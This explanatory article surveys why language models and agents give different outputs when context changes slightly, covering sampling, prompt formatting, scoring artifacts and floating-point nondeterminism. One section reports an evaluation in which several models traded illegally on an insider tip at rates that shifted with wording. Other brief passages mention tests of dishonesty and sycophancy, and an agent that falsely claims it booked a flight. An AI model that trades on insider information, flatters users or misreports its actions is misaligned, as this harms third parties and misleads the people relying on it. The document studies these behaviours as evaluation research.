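# How Small Differences in Context Change What Language Models and Agents Do

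## What is a small difference in context, and how does an agent use its context?

A large language model is a neural network, trained on a great deal of text, that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. The model's context is all the text it has available when it computes the next token: the user's request, the instructions of whoever built the product, any documents, and the model's own output so far. Because the next token depends on all of this, changing one character of the context can change the next token, and then whatever follows from it. Often such a change has no visible effect, but sometimes it leads to a different answer.

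An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, acting through tools such as a database query or a payment command and reading the results. Because software carries out what the model writes, differences in its output have greater consequences. For example, an agent can pay a refund in one attempt at a job and refuse it in another attempt at the same job.

### From context to token

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, work through the computation for a customer-support agent with a disputed refund on its hands. Software first splits the context into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network represents each token position by a list of numbers, the hidden state, and an operation called attention carries information from earlier positions into the last one. The model then compares the last hidden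 state with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a raw score, the logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that governs how random the choice will be. Suppose that only three tokens are possible, each standing for a tool the support agent could call. (A real model would split such long names into several tokens.) With three of the logits from Hydari and Iqbal's example, the formula gives:

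| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.50 | 87.0% | 64.9% | 49.1% |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.6% | 27.7% |
| ask_clarify | 1.00 | 4.3% | 14.5% | 23.2% |

At temperature 1, the probability in the first row is $e^{2.5} = 12.18$ divided by $12.18 + 3.86 + 2.72 = 18.76$, which is 0.649. To pick a token, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. It picks lookup_order if the number is below 0.649, escalate_case if it is from 0.649 up to 0.855, and ask_clarify otherwise. With a draw of 0.30, the agent looks up the order, and with a draw of 0.70, it sends the case to a human. A deterministic algorithm generates the draws from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed and the same probabilities give the same token again.

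Setting the temperature to zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software skips the random draw and picks the token with the highest logit. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, which is 1.15 in this example. Closing a margin that size takes a sizeable disturbance, but a small one can change which token is picked when the top two logits are nearly tied.

The model adds the chosen token to the context and runs the whole computation again. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token continuations.

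Many experiments on this subject set the temperature to zero to remove random sampling. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for its Claude models, Claude Opus 4.7 and later versions reject any temperature other than the default. The guide adds that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier versions, since rounding on the provider's servers can shift the logits slightly.

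### The agent loop

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a cycle of state, output, action, observation and new state. In the refund case, the initial state includes the customer's message about order A173, the company's refund policy, the list of available tools and the current contents of the order database. The model receives part of that state as its context and writes an output, which is structured text naming the tool lookup_order and the order number. Software parses the text into an action and runs the query. The resulting observation is that the order was delivered last week, was paid for by card and has not been refunded before. The software adds the output and the observation to the state, and the model writes its next output from the longer context. That output might be a command to issue the refund.

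If the model had sampled escalate_case first, the observation would have been a ticket number. The model would have continued from a context with no order details, and every later step would have built on that context.

*ReAct* (2022) is an early version of this pattern, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The reasoning stays in the context, so it can affect the next action even though it changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation.

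The software around the model is called the scaffold or harness. It builds the context, runs tool calls and returns their results, and adds a good deal of text that the user never typed. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the engineer Bolin (2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the user's first message, the scaffold inserts a description of file permissions, instructions gathered from several sources, and a note on the current folder and command shell. It then appends each tool call and result. When the conversation grows past a limit, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a step called compaction.

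An early Codex bug shows how a scaffold can change the context by accident. The software did not always list certain outside tools in the same order, so the model could receive an unchanged request with its tool descriptions rearranged. Bolin treats the bug as an efficiency problem, because a changed prompt prevents the reuse of earlier computation, and does not measure whether it affected the model's behavior.

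A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt to the end. Its trajectory is the complete sequence of text that the run produces. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines a trajectory as a chain of text that starts with the initial prompt, followed by the model's first output, the tool's result, the model's second output, and so on until the last tool result. This definition fits scaffolds that only append text, but not those that use compaction, which breaks the chain. The paper also treats an agent as one model paired with one scaffold, so the same model in a different scaffold counts as a different agent.

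### Five kinds of small difference

Hydari and Iqbal's typology sorts the variability of agents by the layer where it enters. Variation can come from token sampling, computation on the provider's servers, how the scaffold assembles the context, output parsing and loop control, or tools and the outside environment. The sixth layer is the business consequence, where variation from the other five results in a different refund decision or report.

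The typology is useful for finding a fault, because each layer needs its own remedy. Fixing the seed makes the sampling repeatable, but it cannot hold a database row still or stop a web service from timing out. For the question of what changes an agent's behavior, it helps to regroup the sources by what reaches the model:

| Kind of difference | In the refund case | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
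| Rounding error | A logit comes out as 2.5000 on one server and 2.5001 on another | Nothing |
| Different sampled token | The draw lands on escalate_case | Only its effects |
| Formatting | An extra blank line, or order fields in another sequence | Nothing, if the scaffold caused it |
| Wording that keeps the meaning | "Please refund me" or "I want my money back" | The user's own words, but no rewording by the scaffold |
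| Accumulated material | Earlier lookups, error messages, notes from a previous conversation | Some of it, depending on the product |

A rounding error changes the numbers inside the network but leaves the tokens in the context identical. It creates a difference in context once it changes which token the model outputs. Similarly, retries and timeouts in the agent's loop affect the model through what they leave in the context, such as an error message.

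Accumulated material is also distinct because it can give an agent good reason to change what it does. If a lookup shows that the company already refunded order A173 last week, the agent should decline a second refund, whereas an extra blank line gives it no reason to change its decision. A test that counted a change in behavior as instability in both cases would penalize the agent for using evidence it had gathered.

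### Randomness and sensitivity

A model's output can vary because of randomness, where the same input can lead to different outputs, or sensitivity, where a slightly different input leads to a different output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish the two as consistency and robustness and call for separate tests. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends repeating fixed inputs to estimate randomness, and changing the prompt's case, spacing or wording to estimate sensitivity. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of models that analyze customer feedback, a clean repeat uses the same prompt, documents, provider settings and path through the software.

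A system with no randomness can be extremely sensitive to small changes. Suppose the refund agent runs at temperature zero on a perfectly repeatable computer, and we change one logit so that lookup_order has 2.50 and escalate_case has 2.49. The agent will choose lookup_order in every one of a thousand repeats. If deleting a space from the request raises escalate_case to 2.51, the agent will choose escalate_case every time instead. At temperature 1, the agent is far more random, but its probabilities are hardly sensitive to the same edit, which raises the probability of escalate_case only from 44.7% to 45.2%.

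Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured both properties on the same tasks. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash 150 requests that each required a correct tool call, and repeated each request ten times at temperature zero. Between one and four of the 150 tasks switched between right and wrong across the repeats, depending on the model. They also sent every request in four forms with the same meaning: with whitespace collapsed, with a generic instruction before it, with a generic instruction after it, and with neutral labels around it. Each model's average accuracy stayed within about two percentage points across these forms, but the set of tasks it got right partly changed.

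The paper reports that the prompt changes had 11 to 58 times the effect of plain repetition. That ratio is too high because it compares the spread of results on single tasks under prompt changes with the spread of an average over 150 tasks under repetition. Averaging over 150 independent tasks by itself shrinks a spread about twelvefold.

Two runs of the 8B Llama model disagree on roughly 0.1% of tasks when the prompt is the same and roughly 2.7% when its form differs, according to a task-by-task recalculation from the published numbers. For Gemini the shares are about 1.2% and 3.5%, and for the 70B Llama model both are close to 1%. The 8B model is therefore almost perfectly repeatable but clearly sensitive to the form of the prompt. Gemini shows the same pattern to a lesser degree, and the 70B model shows no sign of it. These results cover only single tool calls, where a difference has no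 later steps to affect.

### Levels of divergence and the noise floor

Two runs that start alike can diverge at four levels. The lowest is the token, where Bjarnason and his coauthors record the first position at which two trajectories differ. The second is the agent's actions, meaning which tools it called, in what order and with what arguments. Rabanser and colleagues compare how often each type of action occurs, and count how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one sequence of actions into the other. The third is meaning, which is harder to score because a person or a program must judge whether two texts or plans are equivalent. The last is the outcome, the state of the world after the run.

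A divergence at one level implies little about the next. "We have issued your refund" and "Your refund is on its way" differ in tokens but mean much the same to the customer. Doing two lookups in reverse order changes the agent's actions but may leave the result the same. One wrong digit in an order number changes very few tokens but can send the refund to a stranger. Two runs can also end with the same message but different outcomes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

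At any of these levels, runs differ somewhat even when nobody changes anything, and the size of that difference is the noise floor. If an experimenter edits a prompt and 15% of the answers change, they learn little about the edit's effect until they know the noise floor.

A second comparison, with a trivial edit, is often needed as well, because any edit may change the answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed its answer 14.9% of the time, and rewording one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without the second comparison, the first result would have looked like sensitivity to gender. The same method found a clear gender bias when models guessed occupations from biographies, so the stricter comparison does not erase every effect.

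### Success over repeated attempts

Researchers usually summarize outcomes with a success rate, which has three versions. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in shopping and air travel, arguing that such work needs an agent that succeeds every time.

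If attempts are independent and one attempt at a given task succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@k for that task is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$, the form that *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) also uses. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. Raising to the power comes first and averaging second, and that order is why two agents with the same pass@1 can score so differently:

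| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B has an even chance on every task | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

For agent A, half the tasks have $p = 1$ and half have $p = 0$, and raising either number to a power leaves it unchanged. For agent B, every task contributes $0.5^5$, or 1 in 32. A user can learn which tasks to give agent A. With agent B, retrying will nearly always help if someone can recognize a good result, but no task is safe to leave to a single attempt. Consistency alone does not make an agent good, since agent A fails the same half of its tasks every time.

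Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and his coauthors ran DeepSWE-preview, an open-weight coding model, ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. In one scaffold, its pass@1 was 34.4%, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If the model had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%, so much of its success came from tasks it solved reliably.

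Current models differ in how consistent their results are when they repeat a task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54.2% of one group of 48 tasks right at least once in three attempts and 31.2% right all three times. For GPT-6 Astra, on another group of tasks, the two figures were equal, so it got each task either right every time or wrong every time.

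Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs by calculating the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so its estimated pass^5 is 22%. The estimate assumes that every attempt starts from the same place, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly that earlier attempts must leave the outside state unchanged for later ones. For example, if the first attempt pays a refund and nobody resets the database, the second attempt is a different task because the refund has already been paid.

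In τ-bench, the database starts afresh each time, but a language model plays the customer and may phrase the same complaint differently. A low pass^k reflects both the agent's own randomness and its sensitivity to the customer's wording, and we cannot separate the two from the score alone.

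## How much do small changes of wording or format change what a model does?

Small changes of wording or format can shift a model's accuracy, or how often it breaks a rule, by anywhere from zero to more than 80 percentage points. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models and tasks, some comes from how researchers score the answers, and some would appear even if they ran the same prompt twice.

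### Early measurements

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of formatting alone. They wrote a grammar of plausible prompt layouts, in which the words stay the same while capital letters, separators, spacing and the numbering of options vary. Each prompt contained one or five worked examples in the same layout as the question. For each task, they subtracted the lowest accuracy under any layout from the highest and called the difference the spread:

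$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

Here $p_i$ is a format, $D$ is the set of test questions and $m$ is the accuracy. Across 53 classification tasks, with ten randomly chosen formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 76 points, with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a larger search over 320 formats.

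Later papers often quote the 76-point spread, but the spread on a typical task was about a tenth of that. The spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so testing more formats can widen it but never narrow it.

Formatting also affected comparisons between models. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time.

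In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) gave 11,000 classification questions to GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 at temperature zero, and measured both accuracy and how many answers changed. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, more than 500 of GPT-3.5's answers changed, or about 5%. Its accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.4%, a net loss of about 22 correct answers. Without a rerun of the unchanged prompt, we cannot tell how many answers would have changed anyway. The Llama software strips spaces from the end of a prompt, so the added space never reached those models.

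Newer models have replaced all of these, but later work shows the same two kinds of result: a few very large spreads in scores on particular tasks, and many individual answers that change even though the average stays stable.

### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested the effect of changing one character in a prompt. Benchmarks often show a model a few solved questions, with a separator between them, before the one it has to answer. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma, a hash sign and a question mark, and kept everything else the same. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic and professional subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA.

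| Model | Best and worst separator on MMLU | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC-Challenge | Spread on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | line break 52.0%, "&" 33.7% | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | "!" 60.2%, "?" 30.8% | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "!" 65.0%, "#" 41.5% | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | "!" 80.2%, ")" 64.2% | 16.0 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | "@" 78.6%, "?" 33.0% | 45.6 | not reported | not reported |

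Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the question mark brought Gemma's score close to chance. Su and colleagues could rank any of the three smaller open models first by choosing the separator.

The 45.6-point figure for GPT-4o depends heavily on one separator, the question mark. GPT-4o's average over all 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Calculating from the published summary, leaving out the question mark would lower the standard deviation to under 6 points. GPT-4o was still sensitive to the other separators, but far less than the 45.6 points suggest.

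Using a larger model did not consistently reduce the spread. The 70B Llama model's spread was slightly smaller than the 8B version's on MMLU, smaller on ARC-Challenge and larger on CommonsenseQA. Telling the model which character separated the examples raised its average score, which Su and colleagues describe as a gain in robustness. But in their detailed results, the spread on MMLU hardly changed, going from 18.3 to 17.5 points for the 8B model and from 16.0 to 16.5 for the 70B model.

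### A decision about insider trading

In late 2025, researchers tested how wording affects an agent's decision about whether to act, rather than its accuracy on benchmark questions. They used a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had devised for earlier work on deception. The model plays a trading agent for a company in financial trouble. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and warns that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered that the firm had traded on it. The researchers recorded how often the model traded illegally.

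The study compared the original text with 36 other versions of the same dilemma. Some changed only the name of the agent, manager, company or stock. Others changed punctuation, layout, sentence structure or minor numbers, and some rewrote the entire scenario. The study ran each of seven models 300 times on every version, at a temperature of 0.7.

Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B often broke the law, and the wording had a strong effect on how often. Three of the four never traded illegally under one formulation and did so in 70% to 88% of trials under another. Llama had the largest spread, at 88.7 points. Its violation rate depended even on the name of its employer:

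| Company name | Illegal trades by Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

To measure how much the rate varies by chance, the researchers ran six batches of 300 trials on the original text. The rates differed far less between these batches than between formulations. By a rough calculation, if the true rate were 65% for every company, the lowest and highest of four batches of 300 trials would typically be about 6 points apart, compared with 45 points in the table.

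The full rewrites are harder to interpret than the name changes. One published example changed the "surprise merger announcement" to a major acquisition due the next day, and the loss on the stock from 7% to 8%. A trader might find a tip more tempting if the news is due tomorrow, so part of the effect could be a response to different facts. The full rewrites had the largest average effect of any change, but they also altered the most text.

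All four models traded illegally more often under the original text than under the average reformulation. The researchers suggest that the rewrites may have removed cues that encouraged the models to trade, or that the published scenario may have entered the models' training data along with its discussion of AI misbehavior. They had not yet tested either explanation.

### What a rate of zero can hide

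The other three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, refused to trade illegally under every formulation. Their consistency in this scenario does not show that they are insensitive to wording in general.

One reason is that even with no violations in 300 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The softmax formula supplies another. Suppose that a single token decides between trading and holding, and that a rewording raises the logit for trading by 2 relative to the logit for holding. At temperature 1, the effect on the violation rate depends on where it started:

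| Violation rate before | Violation rate after |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% |

The rewording has the same effect on the logits in every row. In the last row, 300 trials would produce 0.2 violations on average, so the experimenter would most likely see none before or after the rewording. A model's logits can therefore be as sensitive as Llama's while its behavior shows no change, because its margin in this scenario is so wide. A dilemma in which the same model is less certain could reveal the sensitivity. Any test that a model almost always passes or almost always fails can hide sensitivity in the same way.

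### Tests of honesty, persuasion and flattery

In a five-day project in July 2026, a small team extended the question to more models and behaviors. They tested 14 models for dishonesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful claims, and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user). They rewrote each prompt in 26 ways, from typos and layout changes to changes of tone and sentiment. They expected deeper changes to have larger effects and stronger models to be steadier.

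Neither expectation held up. In the sycophancy test, almost all the models changed their behavior more when the team changed the wording than when it repeated the original prompt. The other two tests showed the same result for most models, but less clearly. The effects did not vary consistently with capability or type of change. The main exception was that presenting the situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones, though a few old Llama models accounted for much of that trend.

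The design could have missed a real pattern. The team used two base prompts for the honesty test, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, and ran each variation only four times. On a test scored yes or no, four runs can give only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Many scores were also close to zero or one, where a rewording's effect is hard to see. A hypothetical framing also arguably changes what the user is asking, so a different response may be justified.

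### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring produces much of the reported sensitivity. On multiple-choice tests, scoring software often takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice, without letting the model write an answer. One prompt in their experiment asks the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by a letter. A model that obeys will start with "I", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first word are a poor guide to the option it would pick. In open-ended tests, software may instead count matching words, which gives "Fifty years" only half credit if the reference answer is "50 years".

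To measure the effect of scoring, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each benchmark, the researchers used 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. They scored the answers in the usual rigid way and then with another language model as a judge, which compared each written answer with the correct one.

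Using the judge removed most of the variation. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2-9B's accuracy across the 12 templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional scoring software could already recognize equivalent expressions, its scores were about as stable as the judge's. So stable scoring doesn't require a language model, as long as the scoring method accepts every correct form of the answer.

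Human raters checked one model's answers to all 12 versions of 50 questions from each benchmark, and they agreed closely with the judge. They rated the model right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, and this share rose to nearly half on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues nonetheless present the 73% figure as evidence of minimal variation.

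These results are compatible because a template that helps with one question may hurt with another, and these changes cancel out in an average. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a thesis on training models to be less sensitive to phrasing, attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to such combinations of phrasing and example. Someone comparing two models on a benchmark can often ignore this variation, but it matters to anyone who needs an answer to one particular question.

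The scoring argument has different force for each of the earlier results:

- It could explain much of the formatting effect in Llama 2. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options. When Hua and colleagues tested the 7B chat version of Llama 2 on paraphrased prompts, a judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. They did not rerun the original formats, however.
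- It could also explain much of the single-character effect. Su and colleagues used probabilities for the open models, and for GPT-4o a program that searched for certain patterns in the text. Their first version of that program failed to read the answers correctly. In the standard settings of their evaluation software, MMLU and CommonsenseQA compare the probabilities of bare letters, while ARC-Challenge compares the full text of the options. ARC-Challenge also had the smallest spreads.
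- It explains less of the effect of an added space. Salinas and Morstatter let GPT-3.5 write its answers, tried to read even badly formatted ones, and counted invalid answers separately.
- It cannot easily explain the insider-trading results. A model that buys a stock in one version and holds it in another has made a different decision, and a change of company name gives the scoring software no obvious reason to misread it.

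Probability scoring causes similar problems in larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, in English and Spanish. Scoring each answer option by the best of several phrasings typically brought the two languages' scores closer together.

Language models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one set of answers to 400 harmful requests from six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified the answers as harmful or harmless under 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Most of the variation between versions remained when only the surface wording of the instructions changed. For GPT-4.1's answers, the range was only 2.1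 percentage points.

The disagreement was concentrated in copyright requests, where it is often debatable whether a paraphrase does harm. The measured rate moved by 39.6 points in that category and by no more than 5.4 in any other. The judge's task in the experiment by Hua and colleagues was easier because it had the correct answer to compare with. Its stability does not extend to tests of honesty or sycophancy, where the judge must interpret a definition.

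### Are stronger models less sensitive?

The available measurements show no steady decline in sensitivity as models improve, and none covers the strongest models of late 2026. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment on models released in 2026, described in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They gave 13 models 100 short questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, changing only the sentence that stated this requirement. A program counted the words, so a correct answer in unfamiliar wording could not be marked wrong.

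Each percentage below is based on 300 answers, and N is the required number. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are from 2026, and GPT-4o mini is from 2024.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 80.7% | 63.7% | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 78.3% | 42.7% | 40.0% | 21.7% |
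| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 67.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 40.0% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 59.7% | 54.3% | 50.3% | 27.3% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 67.0% | 62.3% | 54.3% | 27.7% |
| Use no word count except N. | 24.0% | 32.3% | 41.7% | 23.3% |

Results changed little when the same instruction was run again. Zhan and colleagues ran the first instruction in two separate experiments, and the average over 11 models was 49.5% in one and 49.2% in the other. None of the 11 moved by more than 2.7 points. They set aside two Gemini models, whose recorded answers were abnormally short.

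Ambiguity cannot explain all of the differences either. Five people read the instructions, and all of them took "no length other than N words" to mean exactly N words, yet that wording still lowered the average by 12.2 points. The five readers interpreted "Use no word count except N" the same way in 90% of their judgments.

How robust a model seems can depend heavily on which wordings are tested. In the other experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest range of the 11 models, with a success rate between 78% and 82% across six different instructions, including "Do not use more or fewer than N words". In the table above, it has the largest range, at 56.7 points. Negative phrasing is not the only cause of this larger range, because a plain statement that the total number of words "should be exactly N" reduced its success rate to 35.7%.

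Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the effect users would see. The researchers turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning and capped answers at 120 tokens, but a model that reasons first could count the words in a draft and correct it. Requiring an exact word count also put most models' success rates in the middle of the scale, where changes are easiest to see. When any answer of 8 to 12 words was acceptable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at least 98.7% of the time with each of the three wordings tested.

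Other comparisons of weaker and stronger models disagree:

- *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a small model that generates paraphrases to test whether other models keep giving the correct answer. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase. On the hardest of three question sets, however, GPT-5 still failed on about 10% of single paraphrases and on about 25% of questions when its worst result counted. The test included only questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, some of them probably by luck, so it would have missed a few on a simple repeat.
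- *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) reports the reverse within families of models. GPT-OSS-120B was less stable than the 20B version on several measures, although some of the changes added misleading context and did more than reword the problem.
- *aiXamine* (2026) rewrote test items in styles such as tweets, Shakespeare and the Bible. GPT-5 and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model both had an average accuracy of 89.5%, Claude 4.5 had 88.1%, and GPT-4o had 87.0%. These figures combine ability with robustness, because a model can score higher simply by knowing more.

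Wording can also affect whether a model accepts a request that it should reject. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models that turn an operator's request into a formal performance target for a computer service. Rephrasing the requests lowered the rate at which the models rejected invalid ones in 15 of 16 setups, by up to 18.8 points. A drop in nearly every setup suggests that the effect is not just random variation. Adding examples to the prompt made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

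Some decisions hold steady under rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would protect first in situations such as a watercolor painting and a dog in a raincoat being caught in the rain. Two other models checked that each rewording kept the meaning. Across 262 pairs of original and reworded questions, with four answers to each rewording, the study found no statistically reliable shift in any model's preference for protecting the living being first. If those preferences were already strong, a rewording could have moved the logits without changing many choices, as it could for the models that never traded illegally.

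## Why can the same request get different answers at temperature zero?

Temperature zero removes the random draw, so if the same model gives different answers to identical context tokens, the logits must have differed. They differ because computers round numbers as they add them, and a server does not always add the same numbers in the same order.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation: a fixed number of digits, plus an exponent that sets the scale. The gap between neighboring numbers therefore grows with their size. In the standard 64-bit format, numbers close to $10^{16}$ are 2 apart, so there is no room for $10^{16} + 1$, and the computer rounds it back to $10^{16}$. As a result, the same three numbers can have two different sums:

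$$(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1$$

$$10^{16} + (-10^{16} + 1) = 10^{16} - 10^{16} = 0$$

In the first line, the computer cancels the large numbers before adding the 1. In the second, it adds the 1 to a large number first, and the 1 is lost to rounding.

Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which are much coarser. The most common, bfloat16, keeps only two or three decimal digits, and the next number it can hold after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

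Each logit is a sum of often thousands of terms, one for each number in the last hidden state. Every layer computes many more such sums, and the layers can enlarge or shrink a rounding error before it reaches the logits.

### How a rounding error changes the chosen token

Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. Suppose the refund agent's logits should be 10.02 for lookup_order and 10.00 for escalate_case. In bfloat16, both round to 10.00, so they tie. Hydari and Iqbal note that at temperature zero, software typically breaks a tie by choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If that is escalate_case, the agent sends the case to a human.

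Now suppose that adding the numbers in a different order gives lookup_order a logit of 10.04 before the final rounding. The nearest bfloat16 number is 10.0625, so the tie disappears, and an error of 0.02 has made the agent look up the order instead.

Yuan and colleagues recorded a model's answers to the same question under two hardware settings. The answers were identical until one word, where the probabilities in one run were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have", and in the other 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have". The difference between the two words' logits was therefore 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. In bfloat16, 0.125 is the spacing between adjacent values from 16 to 32.

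*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports the same figure, 0.125, for the median margin at tokens that flipped when the number of requests on the server changed. It also found that the error was exactly 8 ($2^3$) times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision, and exactly 8,192 ($2^{13}$) times as large in float16 as in the 32-bit format, which has another thirteen.

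### How other users' traffic can change an answer

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a common explanation for the changing order is wrong for language models. In that explanation, which Yuan and colleagues give, a graphics processor (GPU) runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results as they finish. But when the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The programs that run a model on a GPU, called kernels, almost always add in a fixed order for an input of a given size.

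The size of the input is what varies. A server groups the requests of many users into a batch and processes them together, because this uses the GPU more efficiently. When the batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums on its own. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial results. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition. For example, one core might add $10^{16}$, $1$, $-10^{16}$ and $1$ from left to right, or two cores might each add one pair:

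$$((10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1$$

$$(10^{16} + 1) + (-10^{16} + 1) = 0$$

The exact answer is 2, so both are wrong, and by different amounts.

*CoRun* (2026) formally defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch or on its position among them. Most serving software lacks this property. The server will produce the same output if given exactly the same batch, but each user controls only one request in the batch. Other people's requests can therefore change a user's answer, even though none of their text enters the model's context for that user's request.

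LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a widely used serving program, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem. *Detent* (2026) lists several settings that depend on the batch, including how many pieces the software splits the attention sums into and which method it uses to combine results from several GPUs.

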